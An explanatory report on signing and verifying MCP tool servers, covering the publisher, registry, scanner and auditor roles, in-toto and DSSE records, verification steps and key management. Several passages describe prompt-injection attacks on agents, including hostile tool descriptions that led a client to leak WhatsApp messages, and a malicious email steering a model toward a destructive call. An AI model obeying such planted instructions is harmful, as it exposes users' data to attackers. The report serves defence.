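# Signed attestations for AI tool servers: what publishers, registries, scanners and auditors each vouch for

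## What is a tool server, and who can vouch for it?

A tool server is a program that offers callable functions to an AI agent, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or booking a meeting. The agent is a language model inside an application. The model only produces text, so when a task requires action in the outside world, the application calls a function for it and the tool server carries it out. Applications usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The project that maintains the standard reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

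Anyone can write a tool server and publish it, so people who install one are often relying on a stranger's code. Signed statements give them some basis for deciding whether to trust it. The server's publisher can sign it, and the registry that lists or distributes it can add its own signature. A scanner, a service that tests the server automatically, can sign its results, and an auditor who has reviewed the server can sign a conclusion. These parties see different things, so the value of each signature depends on what its signer was able to see.

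### How a host finds and calls a tool

The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. As the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, the host creates a separate component, called a client, for each server it connects to.

The client can start with an optional `server/discover` request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. The client then sends `tools/list`, and the server returns its tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool takes. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list and gives it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the result goes back to the model. In the specification's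 example, the tool `get_weather` takes a location, and a call with "New York" returns the temperature and sky conditions.

Before July 2026, a connection opened with a handshake. The current version of the protocol has dropped the handshake, and every request now carries its own protocol version and client details. The server still supplies the tool list and may change it. In the documentation's example, the list counts as fresh for five minutes.

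This exchange does not establish whether the host should use the server at all. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes an extension to address this and points out that existing checks cover little. A network server's encryption certificate shows that the host reached the address it asked for, but an attacker who owns a domain can get a valid certificate for it. The name a server gives itself is no better as evidence, because two servers may use the same name.

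### Why the code and the descriptions both need trust

A server on the user's machine is an ordinary program that runs with the privileges of the application that started it. Unless something confines it, it can read the files the application can read and open network connections, whatever its tools are supposed to do. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a start-up command that launches a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, a login credential, to an attacker's address. The document recommends that clients run servers in a sandbox that restricts their access to files and the network.

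*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the host usually starts a local server once and keeps it running for the whole session. This makes a dishonest server worse than it first looks, because a single process receives the inputs of every call. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, which helps stop suspicious calls but does little against code that misbehaves during a call that looks normal.

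The descriptions also need to be trusted because, with MCP, the model reads them while deciding what to do. With a conventional programming interface, a developer reads the documentation once and then writes fixed code. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) stress in *MCP-DPT* that tool names, descriptions and schemas enter the model's context before any tool has run, and influence which tool the model picks and which arguments it supplies. An attacker can therefore put instructions to the model in a description.

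*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, recounts a demonstration by researchers in which a client was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's messages from the WhatsApp server. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use. Reading the descriptions at installation would not have revealed the threat, and neither would vetting only the WhatsApp server.

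MCP also lets servers attach annotations to their tools, which are optional properties that describe how a tool behaves. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a blog post that March, Model Context Protocol (2026) called this a compromise in which annotations are hints and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. Some of that knowledge has to come from statements made outside the protocol. For example, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool is unchanged since the user approved it.

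### Local packages and remote services

A local server is a package that the user downloads and the host starts on the same machine. A remote server runs on its operator's computers, and the host reaches it over the web.

A signature lets users verify more about a local package than about a remote service. Someone with a local package has the files and can check that they are the ones somebody signed. A remote user sees only the service's replies and can't tell from them whether the operator is running the signed version, a modified one, or several versions on different machines. To find out, the user needs evidence about the live machine.

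Local servers also carry risks. A local server may have access to the whole machine, while a remote one has no direct access to the user's disk and receives only what the agent sends it. The NSA still prefers a local server for private data, because less of the data leaves the premises.

Some packages are only partly local. *MCP-38* describes a scenario in which a server loads its core code from an outside content network each time it runs. Whoever controls that network can change what the server does without changing the signed package on the user's disk.

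### Digests, signatures and attestations

All four kinds of signer rely on the same few building blocks. The first is the digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. The widely used function SHA-256 computes a 256-bit digest from a file of any size. Changing any byte changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. If two parties' digests match, they can therefore be confident that they mean the same artifact, the exact file or image that someone signs and installs.

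Many package managers already store the digest of whatever they install. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored digest shows that the bytes have not changed since installation, but not whether they were the right bytes in the first place.

A signature ties an artifact's bytes to a party. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the artifact's digest, and anyone with the public key can check that signature against the artifact. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not what the bytes do when they run. Aun and colleagues observe that the signature covers a hidden routine inside the package just as it covers the code around it.

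An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about an artifact, which the statement identifies by its digest. The predicate is the part that contains the claim, such as what source code and build process produced the artifact, or what a scan found. A valid attestation can report a problem with the artifact. For example, if a scanner signs a report that a server steals passwords, software that checks only the signature will report success.

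In this report, "attestation" always means a signed statement about an artifact. The word has other meanings in related work. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a measurement of the software a machine has loaded, which is evidence about a running computer rather than a package. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, uses the word for evidence of what happened in a particular tool call, which an outsider could check without trusting the operator.

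Anybody can generate a key pair, so a valid signature is only as trustworthy as the verifier's reason for accepting the key. The verifier keeps a trust root, which lists the keys or identities it accepts and the kinds of claims it accepts from each. In Metere's design, every entry pairs a public key with the sensitivity levels it may be used to approve, and the host rejects a valid signature if the key is used outside those levels. Keys held by publishers, registries, scanners and auditors should be limited in the same way. For example, a verifier should accept a registry's key for statements about what the registry distributed, but not for statements about the quality of the code.

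Private keys leak, and long-lived ones do the most damage. Nesbitt describes the typical case, in which a project keeps one key online so that its build system can sign releases automatically, and anyone who breaks into that system can then sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the permanent key with one that lasts minutes. The signer logs in with an existing identity, which may belong to a person or an automated build. Sigstore then issues a certificate linking that identity to a fresh key, which the signer uses and throws away. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on recording how AI agents produce software, credits this arrangement with making signing easier, because people can use identities they already have.

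The verifier now checks an identity instead of a stored key. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes how the company's ToolHive software does this for GitHub's MCP server. ToolHive requires a certificate from a particular issuer that names GitHub's own repository and one specific build workflow. A copy built in another repository fails the check, even with a valid Sigstore signature. The check does not help if an attacker takes over the expected workflow, since the certificate will then carry the right name.

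Sigstore also enters each signature in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which later removal or alteration can be detected. The log provides evidence of when the signing took place, so a verifier can check long afterwards that the short-lived certificate was valid at the time. A publisher who monitors the log can also spot signatures that impostors made in its name. An entry is not an endorsement. In slides from July 2026, the IETF (2026), which sets many internet standards, describes the receipt from such a log only as proof of registration.

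### What each of the four is placed to know

The publisher made the artifact, so it knows which source code went in, which dependencies it chose and which machine did the build. It is often the only party that saw all of this. The record of these facts is called the artifact's provenance.

A registry has a record of which account submitted which bytes, under what name and version, and what the registry has distributed since. It has no record of what happened before the upload unless someone supplies evidence. If the publisher has already signed, the registry's signature is a countersignature. As Nesbitt says of signed repository metadata in general, a registry's signature can show that users received the file the registry meant to give them, but not whether the registry should have had that file.

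A scanner can report what its tests flagged in one version of a server, on one date, under one set of rules. It can repeat those tests for each release with far less effort than a human reviewer would need. But malicious code can stay inactive while the tests run, so the server can still get a clean result.

An auditor reviews the server and reaches a judgement, which can cover questions nobody has written a test for, such as whether a tool really needs the access it requests. Audits are slow and expensive, and are limited to what the auditor agreed to look at. The NSA advises organisations that have a code audit process to apply the strictest form of it to MCP servers.

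One organisation may fill several of these roles. Docker, which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, builds many of them itself, each from a fixed source commit. It also has AI agents review incoming updates, and it assigns trust levels to publishers. Docker calls the AI review auditing, but under the definitions used here it is scanning, because a machine does it and an auditor's attestation needs a reviewer who is accountable for the conclusion. Several statements from one company are also weaker evidence than the same statements from independent organisations, since one dishonest employee or one break-in could corrupt them all.

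The four-way division is a way of sorting signers, not an adopted standard. No MCP specification appears to name all four, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated June 2026, still lists supply-chain integrity as an open item. Related schemes divide things differently. The Update Framework, a design for protecting software repositories, also has four "roles", but they are separate signing jobs within one repository, with separate keys to limit the harm if one is stolen. Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort defences by which of six layers of an MCP system must enforce them, and put registries and the whole supply chain into a single layer. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation for a small software project, is closer to the four-way division. It describes a gate that every third-party server must pass before it starts. The gate takes the result of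 the signature check and the scanner's findings as separate inputs, and the operator's policy determines how they are handled.

### A running example: calendar-tools 2.3.1

An invented package, calendar-tools, will serve as the example throughout. A user is about to install version 2.3.1, and the record looks like this:

| Role | Attestation | Version it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Valid signature | 2.3.1 |
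| Registry | Valid countersignature | 2.3.1 |
| Scanner | Valid signature on a clean scan | 2.3.0 only |
| Auditor | None | None |

The publisher's and the registry's signatures match the digest of the file the user is about to install. The scan is genuine and favourable, but its digest is that of an older file, version 2.3.0. The change to 2.3.1 could have been a corrected typo or new code that copies the user's calendar to a stranger. The auditor's row is empty because no auditor has signed anything about the package, which doesn't mean that an auditor rejected it. The package has partial attestation, meaning that some roles have a valid, current attestation for this exact artifact and others do not.

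## How is each role's signature recorded?

Claims from publishers, registries, scanners and auditors must share a format for a verifier to read them all with one program. Nesbitt found in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) that the usual format for software provenance comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording how software is made. The format's two main layers are a Statement, which contains the claim, and an envelope, which contains the Statement and the signatures on it.

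### The Statement

The publisher's Statement for calendar-tools 2.3.1 might look like this in shortened form, with plain names in place of the full web addresses that identify each type in real records.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{ "name": "calendar-tools-2.3.1.tgz",
                "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e..." } }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA build provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
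    "buildDefinition": {
      "resolvedDependencies": [{ "digest": { "gitCommit": "4f0a..." } }] },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "calendar-tools release workflow" } } }
}
```

The `_type` field identifies the format. The specification has reached version 1.1, but the Statement keeps its version 1 identifier, according to in-toto's *Releases*, so older software can still read new records.

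The `subject` field lists the artifacts the claim is about. Each artifact must have a digest, but its name is optional. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match subjects purely by digest, so the "2.3.1" in the file name doesn't affect the match. If a scanner signed a Statement that named version 2.3.1 but gave the digest of 2.3.0, the verifier should treat it as a claim about 2.3.0.

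A subject may list several digests of the same file, computed with different functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. This is risky if the verifier still accepts an old function for which attackers can construct two files with the same digest, because a strong digest listed beside the weak one then gives no protection. The specification requires both sides to agree on which functions are acceptable.

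Software uses the `predicateType` field to interpret the `predicate`. Here the claim is that a particular workflow built the file from a particular source commit. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, also defines a publish attestation with an empty predicate. The type and the signer's identity are enough to convey that this workflow uploaded this file.

### The envelope

A Statement's signatures are stored in the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) that contains it, not in the Statement itself. The envelope has three parts: the encoded Statement, a payload type that identifies the kind of document inside, and a list of signatures.

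The signer signs the payload type together with the document. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) specifies how to join them into one string. For a Statement 412 bytes long, the string would be:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 412 {"_type": ...}
```

The numbers are the lengths of the type and the document in bytes, and they fix where one ends and the other begins.

The signature covers the document's type as well as its contents, so changing the type breaks the signature. Suppose it covered only the contents, and a registry used one key to sign both internal test records and public release records, each consisting of a package name, a version and a digest. An attacker could then relabel a signed test record as a release record, and the signature would still pass. The protocol also advises against generic types such as `application/json`, because two programs could both accept that type and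 read the same document differently.

The envelope can also contain a key ID as a hint about which key made the signature. The hint is unauthenticated, so a verifier may use it to choose which keys to try first but not to decide whether to trust the signer.

Each role needs its own Statement in its own envelope, because the four roles make different claims and all the signatures in an envelope cover the same document. A registry that added its signature to the publisher's Statement above would be vouching for a build it never saw. Multiple signatures are useful when the signers are making the same claim, as when a company wants two of its three release managers to approve each release. The digest in the subject field links the separate Statements by identifying the artifact they all describe.

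### A predicate type for each role

The maintainers of in-toto vet predicate types for common uses, and anyone may define a new one. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates*, a guide to release checks, lists the vetted types as of June 2026. Each of the four roles has a reasonable match among them, but none is made for manual code audits.

| Role | Suitable predicate type | What it records |
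|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Build provenance | Source commit, build system, build run |
| Registry | Release, or the registry's own publish type | Package name, version, registry |
| Scanner | Vulnerability scan or test result | Scanner and findings, or pass, warn or fail |
| Auditor | Verification summary | Who verified, when, against what policy, pass or fail |

The build provenance and verification summary types come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting the path from source code to user. The current version, 1.2, recommends both formats but does not require them.

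In October 2025 the in-toto maintainers accepted a proposal from DeHamer (2025) to rename a field in the release type, which moved the type from version 0.1 to 0.2. Because in-toto treats every version below 1.0 as a major version with its own identifier, a verifier that accepts only the 0.1 type won't recognise a 0.2 record.

The right attestation type for a scanner depends on what it looks for. The vulnerability type suits a search for known flaws, and its fields for the scanner's database and the database's last update help a reader judge a clean result. A hidden instruction in a tool description is not a catalogued flaw, so a scanner that looks for such instructions would do better with the test result type.

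Existing attestation types fit the auditor's role least well. The closest is SLSA's *verification summary*, which lets a trusted party check an artifact against a policy and publish only the decision, so that users don't need to see the evidence and the producer can keep its build process confidential. Its fields include the verifier, the time, the policy and the result, which an audit also needs. But it also requires a list of the levels that the artifact reached, and those normally measure how well the build was protected. A code auditor could define a custom level and use the policy field to point to the scope of the audit. Otherwise, auditors would need a new attestation type, and verifiers would have to add support for it.

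The other two records for calendar-tools, with the `_type` line left out, could look like this. The registry's comes first:

```
{
  "subject": [{ "name": "calendar-tools-2.3.1.tgz",
                "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e..." } }],
  "predicateType": "registry publish record",
  "predicate": { "name": "calendar-tools",
                 "version": "2.3.1",
                 "registry": "Example Registry" }
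}
```

Its three predicate fields follow the publish attestation of npm, the main JavaScript registry, which the tutorial *in toto attestations* reproduces. The scanner's record has a different digest, because it concerns an older file:

```
{
  "subject": [{ "name": "calendar-tools-2.3.0.tgz",
                "digest": { "sha256": "b94d..." } }],
  "predicateType": "in-toto test result",
  "predicate": { "result": "PASSED" }
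}
```

A predicate type's name does not always show who signed the attestation. PyPI and npm both have a "publish" attestation, but the project's own upload workflow signs it on PyPI, while the registry signs it on npm. A verifier that treated every publish attestation as the registry's would attribute the publisher's statement to PyPI.

### Three ways to record a role

None of the three records contains a field for the signer's role. A format could add one for the signer to fill in, such as `"role": "auditor"`. The signature would stop anyone else from changing that field, but it wouldn't stop the signer from entering a false role.

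The predicate type is a second way to indicate the role. It keeps software from treating a build record as a scan, but the signer chooses the type too.

The publisher of calendar-tools could fake an audit by writing a verification summary for version 2.3.1, naming a respected audit firm as the verifier, setting the result to PASSED and signing with its own key. The signature would be valid, the digest would match and the record would have the type that auditors use. Nothing inside the record would expose the fraud, because the publisher wrote all of it.

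The third way is for the verifier to use its trust root to map keys to roles. The verifier might accept build provenance for calendar-tools from the project's release workflow, publish records from the registry's key, and verification summaries only from the keys of audit firms it has chosen. The publisher signed the fake summary, and the mapping doesn't allow the publisher to make audit claims, so the verifier rejects the summary and the auditor's row stays empty. To get around this, the publisher would need an audit firm's private key or a way to edit the verifier's mapping.

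SLSA requires consumers of verification summaries to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. In its example, Google may sign for the verifier "Google Cloud Deploy" but GitHub may not. The verifier field is still mandatory, but it is meant to make records easier to read and debug. Metere's trust root limits each key in a similar way. Metere also locks the list of keys once the host has started, so that an attacker who has manipulated the model cannot add one.

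With such a mapping, the verifier still needs the predicate type to tell a company's two claims apart when that company both builds and scans a server. The mapping therefore has to pair each key with the types of claim it may sign. It also has to pair each publisher's key with particular packages.

Simpler designs leave out the pairing. Bernstein keeps one set of trusted publishers, and *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for signing MCP tool definitions, keeps one list of trusted keys. This works as long as every key belongs to a publisher. If an operator added an auditor's key to such a list, the software would also accept new releases or tool definitions signed with that key.

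### Where the records are stored

npm serves two bundles for each version that has provenance. A bundle is a signed record together with the material needed to check it. One contains the build provenance, with a Sigstore certificate that names the publisher's workflow. The other contains npm's publish attestation, which the registry signs with its own key. Nesbitt reports that npm has produced provenance by default since July 2025 for projects that use trusted publishing, a method in which the build system logs in to the registry with a short-lived credential. Trusted publishing has also accepted builds on CircleCI since April 2026, but npm still limits provenance to builds on GitHub and GitLab.

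PyPI stores attestations per file. One Python release often consists of several files, such as a source archive and ready-made builds for different operating systems, and they may not all have the same attestations. A verifier should therefore report on the file it is about to install rather than on the whole release. SLSA's *Build* guidance on distributing provenance also recommends binding attestations to artifacts rather than releases, partly because projects often add files to a release long after it first appears.

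Signers can attach records to a container image as referrers, which are separate objects in the image registry that point to the image. Attaching one doesn't alter the image or its digest. AGNTCY's *Security Trust Model* describes a directory of AI agents and tool servers that stores signatures, public keys and scan reports this way. The paper explains how publishers sign the directory's records but mentions no signature on the scan reports. An unsigned scan report would not count as a scanner's attestation here.

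A server can also publish a record at a well-known address, a fixed path on its own website where software looks for it. This suits remote services, which give the user no package to inspect. Metere's host fetches a signed document from such an address before it allows any tool call. That document identifies the server by name, version and, optionally, the web hosts where it is valid. It contains no digest of the server's code, so it can show that a trusted signer approved the service but not which code the service runs. Other systems use well-known addresses to distribute keys. For example, a registry in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) publishes its public key at one, along with its earlier keys and their dates.

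McCann's design stores the records inside the package. An outer archive contains the publisher's signature, the registry's countersignature and the compressed source files, so anyone who copies the package also copies the signatures. But the registry has to add a file to the archive after the publisher signs, so the publisher's signature can't cover the whole archive that the user receives. Recording a later scan or audit would require changing the archive again or storing the record separately.

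Scanners and auditors have this problem elsewhere too. SLSA's guidance mainly covers provenance from a package's maintainers and doesn't aim to have registries publish arbitrary third-party attestations. Neither of npm's two bundles is for an outside scanner. A scanner or auditor can use referrers if the server comes as a container image. Otherwise it can publish the record on its own site and enter a digest and a pointer in a transparency log, as SLSA recommends for provenance stored outside the registry.

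### Records that arrive after release

PyPI's rules allow attestations to be added to a file after upload, so a saved record can be out of date even if the package hasn't changed. Nesbitt notes that anyone who collects attestations therefore has to fetch the records again for files already processed.

Scanners and auditors normally add their records late, since they often start work only when a release exists, but SLSA recommends that build provenance accompany the artifact at publication. For calendar-tools 2.3.1, the lack of a matching scan means only that the verifier found none at the time of the lookup. A scan could appear later and could be unfavourable, so a report on the package should give the date of the lookup.

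The signature on an envelope reveals any edit to the contents, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that it does not prevent deletion. Whoever stores the records could leave out a bad scan. in-toto recommends writing policies so that ignoring a record can never turn a refusal into an approval. Requiring a good scan for approval meets this recommendation. If a policy instead refused only servers with a bad scan, hiding the scan would get the server approved.

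SLSA also recommends that nobody overwrite an attestation after publication. A changed build should get a new release. That doesn't suit repeated scans, because the file stays the same while the scanner's rules improve. AGNTCY's directory, for example, rescans a record once the last result is more than seven days old. If each scan produces a separate dated attestation, the old results remain available and the verifier can choose the most recent.

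### Signatures over tool definitions

The records described so far cover packages, but the model receives tool definitions that the server sends while it is running. If the package contains the tool descriptions as fixed text, the publisher's signature covers them. But a server can also assemble its descriptions at start-up or download them from elsewhere, so the signed package may not contain the text the model receives. Several designs therefore sign the definitions directly.

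This raises a problem with JSON, the text format that MCP messages use. These two lines contain the same definition:

```
{"name": "list_events", "description": "List events"}
{"description":"List events","name":"list_events"}
```

A tool definition arrives inside a longer message, and software along the way may parse it and write it out again with different spacing or field order. The two versions then have different bytes and different digests, so a signature on one fails on the other. *AEX* (2026), a design for signing the responses of language-model services, explains that numbers cause the same problem, since 1 and 1.0 are the same value written in different characters. DSSE avoids this because its envelope carries the exact bytes that the signer signed.

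Canonical JSON solves this with fixed rules for writing the data. The most common set, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in only one way. The second line above is already in that form. The signer and the verifier each convert the definition before they compute anything, so they get the same bytes as long as they use the same rules. Metere's canonical form, for example, also sorts the items in lists, which the common scheme leaves in their original order.

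*Tool Signing Specification v1* puts the signature in an extra field of the tool definition. To check it, the verifier removes that field, converts the rest to canonical JSON, and joins it with the payload type in the same way as DSSE. The draft gives the length of the payload type as 35 bytes in one place, which is correct, but as 38 in another. A program that used 38 would produce signatures that programs using the correct length would reject.

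The draft's signature covers the tool's name, description and input schema, but not the time of signing, which is stored in the field that the verifier removes. Anyone who passes the definition along can therefore change the date without invalidating the signature. The draft also has no protection against replay, so a server could present an old definition with a genuine signature after the publisher has replaced it. *ETDI* (2025), another proposal for signing MCP tools, also has the provider sign the version number and the permissions the tool needs. A client that stores the last version it approved can then detect an older one.

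Signed definitions help most when the signing key is not on the server. *MCP-38* describes an attacker who breaks into an approved server weeks after a security review and adds data-stealing instructions to the description of its `read_file` tool. A client that checks signatures will reject the new description unless the server holds the key, in which case the attacker can sign it. The attacker could also leave the description alone and change the tool's code, which a signature over the definition does not cover.

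A format's name does not always indicate what its signature covers. Bernstein signs a server's manifest, a short file that describes the package. The signature covers the server's name, version and publisher, plus an optional digest of the package. Without the digest, a valid signature covers neither the tool descriptions nor the code.

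## How does a verifier check a signature and the signer's right to the role?

A verifier starts with the file the user is about to install, the attestations it has found for that file, and its own trust root. It checks each attestation in the same seven steps and rejects it at the first step that fails.

1. Compute the file's digest. The verifier does this itself, from the bytes it is about to install and with a function it accepts, usually SHA-256. A digest copied from the download page would be no use, because an attacker who swapped the file could have changed the page too.
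2. Match the digest to the attestation's subject. This catches altered files, and genuine attestations that concern another version.
3. Find the signer in the trust root, either as a key or as an identity in a Sigstore certificate. This catches strangers, who can make a valid signature with a key they generated a minute ago.
4. Confirm that the signer may act in this role. The trust root entry has to allow this signer to make this type of claim about this package. This catches a known publisher that signs its own audit.
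5. Verify the signature with the signer's public key. If the key comes from a Sigstore certificate, the verifier also checks that Sigstore issued it. This catches changes to the document after signing, and forgers who name a trusted key they don't have.
6. Check time and revocation. The key must have been valid when it signed, and its owner must not have reported it stolen. The verifier may also set a maximum age for some claims, such as scans.
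7. Read the predicate. This catches bad news with a good signature, such as a scan that the server failed.

Steps 2 to 4 use text that the verifier has not authenticated, such as the subject's digest and the predicate type. This is safe as long as the verifier accepts nothing until step 5 passes. in-toto's *Validation model* checks signatures first. Its pseudocode tries each signature against each recognised key, collects the names of the signers whose keys match, and only then opens the Statement and compares digests. Software that follows this order never has to parse a document from an unknown signer.

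The pseudocode ends by passing the predicate and the signers' names to a separate policy program. The pseudocode itself does not check roles, so an implementer who stopped there would accept a publisher's fake audit, since the publisher is a recognised signer. It also handles one attestation at a time, so the implementer has to decide how to combine attestations from the four roles.

SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* offers a precedent for step 4 by pairing each build system in the trust root with the highest security level the verifier will accept from it. SLSA warns that even its Build Level 3 does not protect against a malicious insider at the build platform, so verifiers should consider carefully which platforms they list.

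Entries that identify a signer by name are also risky because someone else can take over the name. Nesbitt notes that npm's trusted publishing settings were tied to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. npm now cancels settings that are not validated within 48 hours.

### Running calendar-tools through the steps

Suppose the user's trust root has three entries that apply to calendar-tools. They allow the project's release workflow to sign build provenance for this package, the registry's key to sign publish records, and the scanner's key to sign test results. The digest of the 2.3.1 file begins with 7c1e.

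| Role | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Passes all seven steps | Digest matches, and the workflow may sign build provenance |
| Registry | Passes all seven steps | Digest matches, and the key may sign publish records |
| Scanner | Fails at step 2 | The scan's digest begins with b94d, which is version 2.3.0 |
| Auditor | No check to run | The verifier found no attestation |

The scan would pass all seven steps if checked against the 2.3.0 file. The publisher's fake audit from the previous section passes steps 1 to 3, which is further than the scan gets with 2.3.1, but fails at step 4 because the trust root allows the publisher to sign only build provenance. A verifier that merged steps 3 and 4 and checked only whether it knows the signer would accept the fake audit.

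### A worked case: Attested Tool-Server Admission

Attested Tool-Server Admission, Metere's proposed extension, applies a similar check to live servers. Metere's company, Enclawed, already ships the extension in its agent software. The signed document that the host fetches from the server's website also states the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The default scale has six levels, starting with "public" and "internal", and organisations can define their own. A hospital, for example, could have separate levels for ordinary and especially sensitive health records.

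The host makes eight checks in a fixed order and refuses the server at the first failure:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The document describes an MCP server | A signed manifest for another kind of software |
| It includes a key ID and a signature | An unsigned document |
| The key is in the trust root | An unknown signer |
| The key has not expired | A signer whose end date has passed |
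| The key may approve this level | A key limited to "internal" approves "restricted-plus" |
| The signature is valid | Someone raised the level after signing |
| The level is high enough for the task | An "internal" server for "restricted-plus" data |
| The server's address is on the document's list, if it has one | A genuine document copied to another site |

The fifth check corresponds to step 4 above, but it limits keys by sensitivity level, not by role. A key that may approve servers up to "internal" could belong to a publisher, an auditor or the operator's own security team, and the trust root doesn't record which. To use the design for all four roles, an implementer would need to add the permitted claim types to every entry in the trust root. The design also has no equivalent of steps 1 and 2, because the document has no digest of the server's code.

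An agent can call only the tools that the operator has listed for each admitted server. The host refuses any other call before sending anything over the network. In Metere's main example, an agent uses Google's Gmail server with a list that includes `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If a malicious email leads the model to call `delete_everything`, the host blocks the call, even if the server offers a tool with that name. The list doesn't control what the permitted tools do, so a malicious server could still misuse the data it receives through `search_threads`.

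The Gmail example has no signed document because Google doesn't publish one. Enclawed signs its own connector for the Gmail server and treats that signature as the approval. The user therefore relies on Enclawed's judgement of Google's service. Only the tool list and the record of decisions work as they would for a server with its own signed document.

Metere ran 48 automated tests of the design, and all passed. In these tests, the host rejected 31 tool names disguised with tricks such as invisible characters and changes of case. It also rejected 12 invalid documents, each at the expected check, and accepted two valid ones. In a larger test, the language model Llama 3.2 generated 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected them all.

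The large numbers add less evidence than they might seem to, because the host compares tool names exactly and the model had no trusted private key, so better tricks would not have helped it. The tests mainly show that the code follows the design. The tests also revealed that an earlier version did not properly tie a document to the server's address, and Metere added the last check in the table to fix this flaw. In a separate trial with Google's live Gmail server, the host passed on a permitted call and blocked one that was not on the list.

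The scheme is weakest at ending an approval. The document has no expiry date, and the host has no way to look up whether a key has been stolen. Metere leaves both to future work. Until then, a document stays valid as long as its key does. A signer who changes its mind about one server can't withdraw only that approval, and removing the key from the trust root would also block every other server approved with that key.

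When a key expires, the host rejects every document signed with it, because the host compares the key's end date with the current time. That may be acceptable for a live service, whose operator can publish a new document, but it would be a poor rule for packages, which people install years after release. A package verifier should instead compare the key's dates with the time of signing, for which a transparency log can provide evidence.

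### Replacing keys without losing trust

A trust root has to change as signers replace their keys, and an attacker who could change it could approve anything. The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this by dividing signing into four jobs. Root keys sign the list of keys valid for the other three jobs. Targets keys sign the list of files and their digests. A snapshot key signs a record of which lists are current, and a timestamp key regularly signs a short-lived statement that the record is fresh.

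The client comes with the root public keys already installed. TUF lets each role require signatures from a minimum number of different keys, called a threshold. With a threshold of three out of five, an attacker has to steal three keys, while the owners can lose two and still sign. To replace a root key, the owners sign a new list with enough of the old keys, so clients that trusted the old list can accept the new one. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* compares this to a quorum electing the keys for daily use. Root keys are seldom needed, so their owners can store them in places that are hard to reach, which also makes them harder to steal.

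If an attacker steals fewer root keys than the threshold, the owners can remove the stolen keys through an ordinary replacement. If the attacker reaches the threshold, no signed message can repair the damage, because the attacker can sign one too. TUF then recommends delivering new root keys by another route and assuming that attackers have already taken over the affected machines.

The timestamp protects against an attacker who hides a change. Suppose a registry drops a stolen key from its list, but an attacker who controls the download server keeps sending users the old list. The old list's signature is genuine, so it would pass a signature check. But the attacker can't produce new timestamps, so the client detects a problem once the last one expires. Nesbitt explains that even an attacker who steals the timestamp key can't add a file or approve a new key. Snapshot version numbers only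 go up, so the client also detects a list older than the one it has.

Delegation lets one signer authorise another for part of its job. In TUF, the holder of the targets keys can name a second signer, limit it to certain files, and revoke the delegation at any time by signing a new list that leaves that signer out. A company could do the same for tool servers. Its security team could allow an audit firm to sign audit claims about database servers only, then publish a list without the firm when the contract ended. The team would still be responsible for the choice, since the delegating signer in TUF keeps its own authority.

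TUF also forbids making online keys, which sign automatically, the final authority for files that users install. This matters most for scanners, because a scanner that signs a result for every new release almost has to keep its key online, where a break-in would expose it. By the same reasoning, a clean scan alone should not be enough to admit a server.

Implementers can build on existing systems instead of starting from scratch. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a specification for distributing developer tools, adds its own fields to TUF's signed lists and relies on TUF for key replacement, expiry and rollback protection.

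### When a key is stolen

Revocation only works if the verifier learns of it, which can take days. For example, eMudhra, a company that issues website certificates, generated eight of its certificates incorrectly, so that anyone could work out their private keys. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October 2026, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

Many other programs don't check for revoked certificates and contain their own copy of the list of trusted issuers, so they needed a software update. *Trust Stores Are Dependencies Too* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the result for Python, where every project environment may have its own copy. The package installer pip has one too, so users have to use the old pip to download the new one. Of 29 such lists bundled in critical packages, 26 contained issuers that Mozilla had already removed.

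MCP hosts could easily repeat this. If every host application shipped its own list of trusted publishers, scanners and auditors, each host would keep accepting a stolen scanner key until the host's next update. A single trust root per machine or per organisation would be easier to correct. Some security policies also make users wait several days before installing a new release, which makes sense for ordinary packages but delays urgent changes to a trust root. Nesbitt recommends exempting trust root updates from the wait.

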